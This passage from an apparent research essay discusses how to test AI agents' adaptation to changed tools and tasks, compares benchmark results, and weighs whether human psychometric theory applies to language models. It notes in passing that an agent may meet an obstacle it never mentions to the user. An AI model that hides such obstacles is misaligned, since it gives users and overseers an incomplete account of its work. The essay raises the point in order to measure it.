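| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 80 | 74 | 39 |

GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5 scored almost the same when the task did not change, but when new tools became the reliable ones, GPT-5.5 lost 11 points and MiMo-V2.5 lost 40. GPT-5.5 often called several groups of tools in one turn, so it could complete the work without settling on the right group. A test should therefore record how many calls an agent makes as well as whether it succeeds.

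The test should include several kinds of change and keep scoring performance for some time after each. In Huang and colleagues' study, the advantage agents gained from saved experience fell by about 36 points when resources moved or changed names, and by about 37 when different tools became necessary. By the fourth task, the advantage had recovered almost completely after resources moved or changed names, but was still nearly 9 points down after the change in tools.

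The agent also has to have done the practice itself. Xu and colleagues gave some agents a history written by the researchers, in which the earlier agent had checked its result. These agents copied the check along with the rest of the history. When the experience was outdated, they succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves.

A third group of copies should start on the changed version without the practice, like the comparison group proposed for the tank game. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of how models adapt through their context, also recommends comparing agents that have no memory, only recent memory, full memory, or a correct statement of the current rule. The agents given the rule show how well an agent can do when it doesn't have to discover the change.

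Researchers should record separately whether the agent detected the change, whether it altered its method and whether it told the user, because a score for the finished work may not show that the agent met an obstacle it never mentioned.

Good estimates would take many runs. If each run only passes or fails, and models A and B have the success rates in the invented example, a researcher would need to run each model about 400 times on the changed task and 400 times on the unchanged one for an 80% chance of showing that the change lowers A's success rate more than B's. That many runs would be practical for short tasks but expensive for long ones. Running one model 800 times is like testing one person 800 times. The results would describe that model well, but researchers would still need to test many models from different developers to learn whether general scores predict how much a change lowers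 success.

### Whether human test theory applies to models

One reason to expect general capability to carry over is that benchmarks predict one another well. Zhu predicted each model's results on four benchmarks of paid or multi-step work from its average on the other 11. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, while release date and other basic facts about the models accounted for 46%, so a general score adds information beyond how new a model is. But these benchmarks test different tasks, not the same task before and after a change.

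In Ye's experiment, the higher a model's general score, the less it lost when new tools became the reliable ones, though four models would fall in that order by chance about one time in 24. Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks, and stronger models tended to lose fewer points when the tasks changed. The published scores imply rank correlations between ordinary performance and points lost of −0.57, −0.46 and −0.29, but with so few models, each could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to design the changes and kept only those it could sometimes overcome, which probably made GPT-5.5 look more adaptable. The results at least show that the opposite pattern, found in the test with rewritten tools, is not a general rule.

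Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the main case against applying human tests to models. A test score is evidence about an ability only if the test works in the same way for everyone who takes it. In the simplest model, a person's score on one question or subtest is:

*score* = α + λ × *ability* + *error*

Here α is the expected score when the ability is zero, and λ is how much the score rises per unit of ability. Researchers can compare two populations fairly only if α and λ are the same in both, a property called measurement invariance. Vocabulary, for example, is a good indicator of GMA in people, partly because people with higher GMA learn more words from the same reading. Language models have all processed far more text than anyone could read, so a vocabulary test might barely distinguish between them.

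The most direct evidence for this objection comes from personality tests. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two studies in which models' answers formed arbitrary factors that didn't match those found in people. Ability tests look more promising. Zhu cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average across 591 models. Sühr and colleagues argue that findings like this may reflect only model size and the amount of training data.

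Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that puzzles designed to measure intelligence fail to predict how well models answer questions, summarise or write code, and that researchers should measure performance across many tasks instead. Zhu's result is compatible with this, because an average of 11 varied benchmarks is much closer to what they propose than a score on one kind of puzzle.

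The two sides disagree less about rankings than about what the scores mean. Hardt, a machine learning researcher whose view Sühr and colleagues discuss, defends benchmarks because models often rank in the same order on new data. For instance, when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, but say that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. Rival commercial models rarely are.

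If models with a high general score reliably lost less performance when their tools changed, a buyer could use the score to choose a model, whether it reflected intelligence, size or careful training. Sühr and colleagues' argument is therefore a stronger objection to applying numbers from human studies to AI systems, such as the 0.32 from the tank game, than to forecasts that researchers have tested on models.
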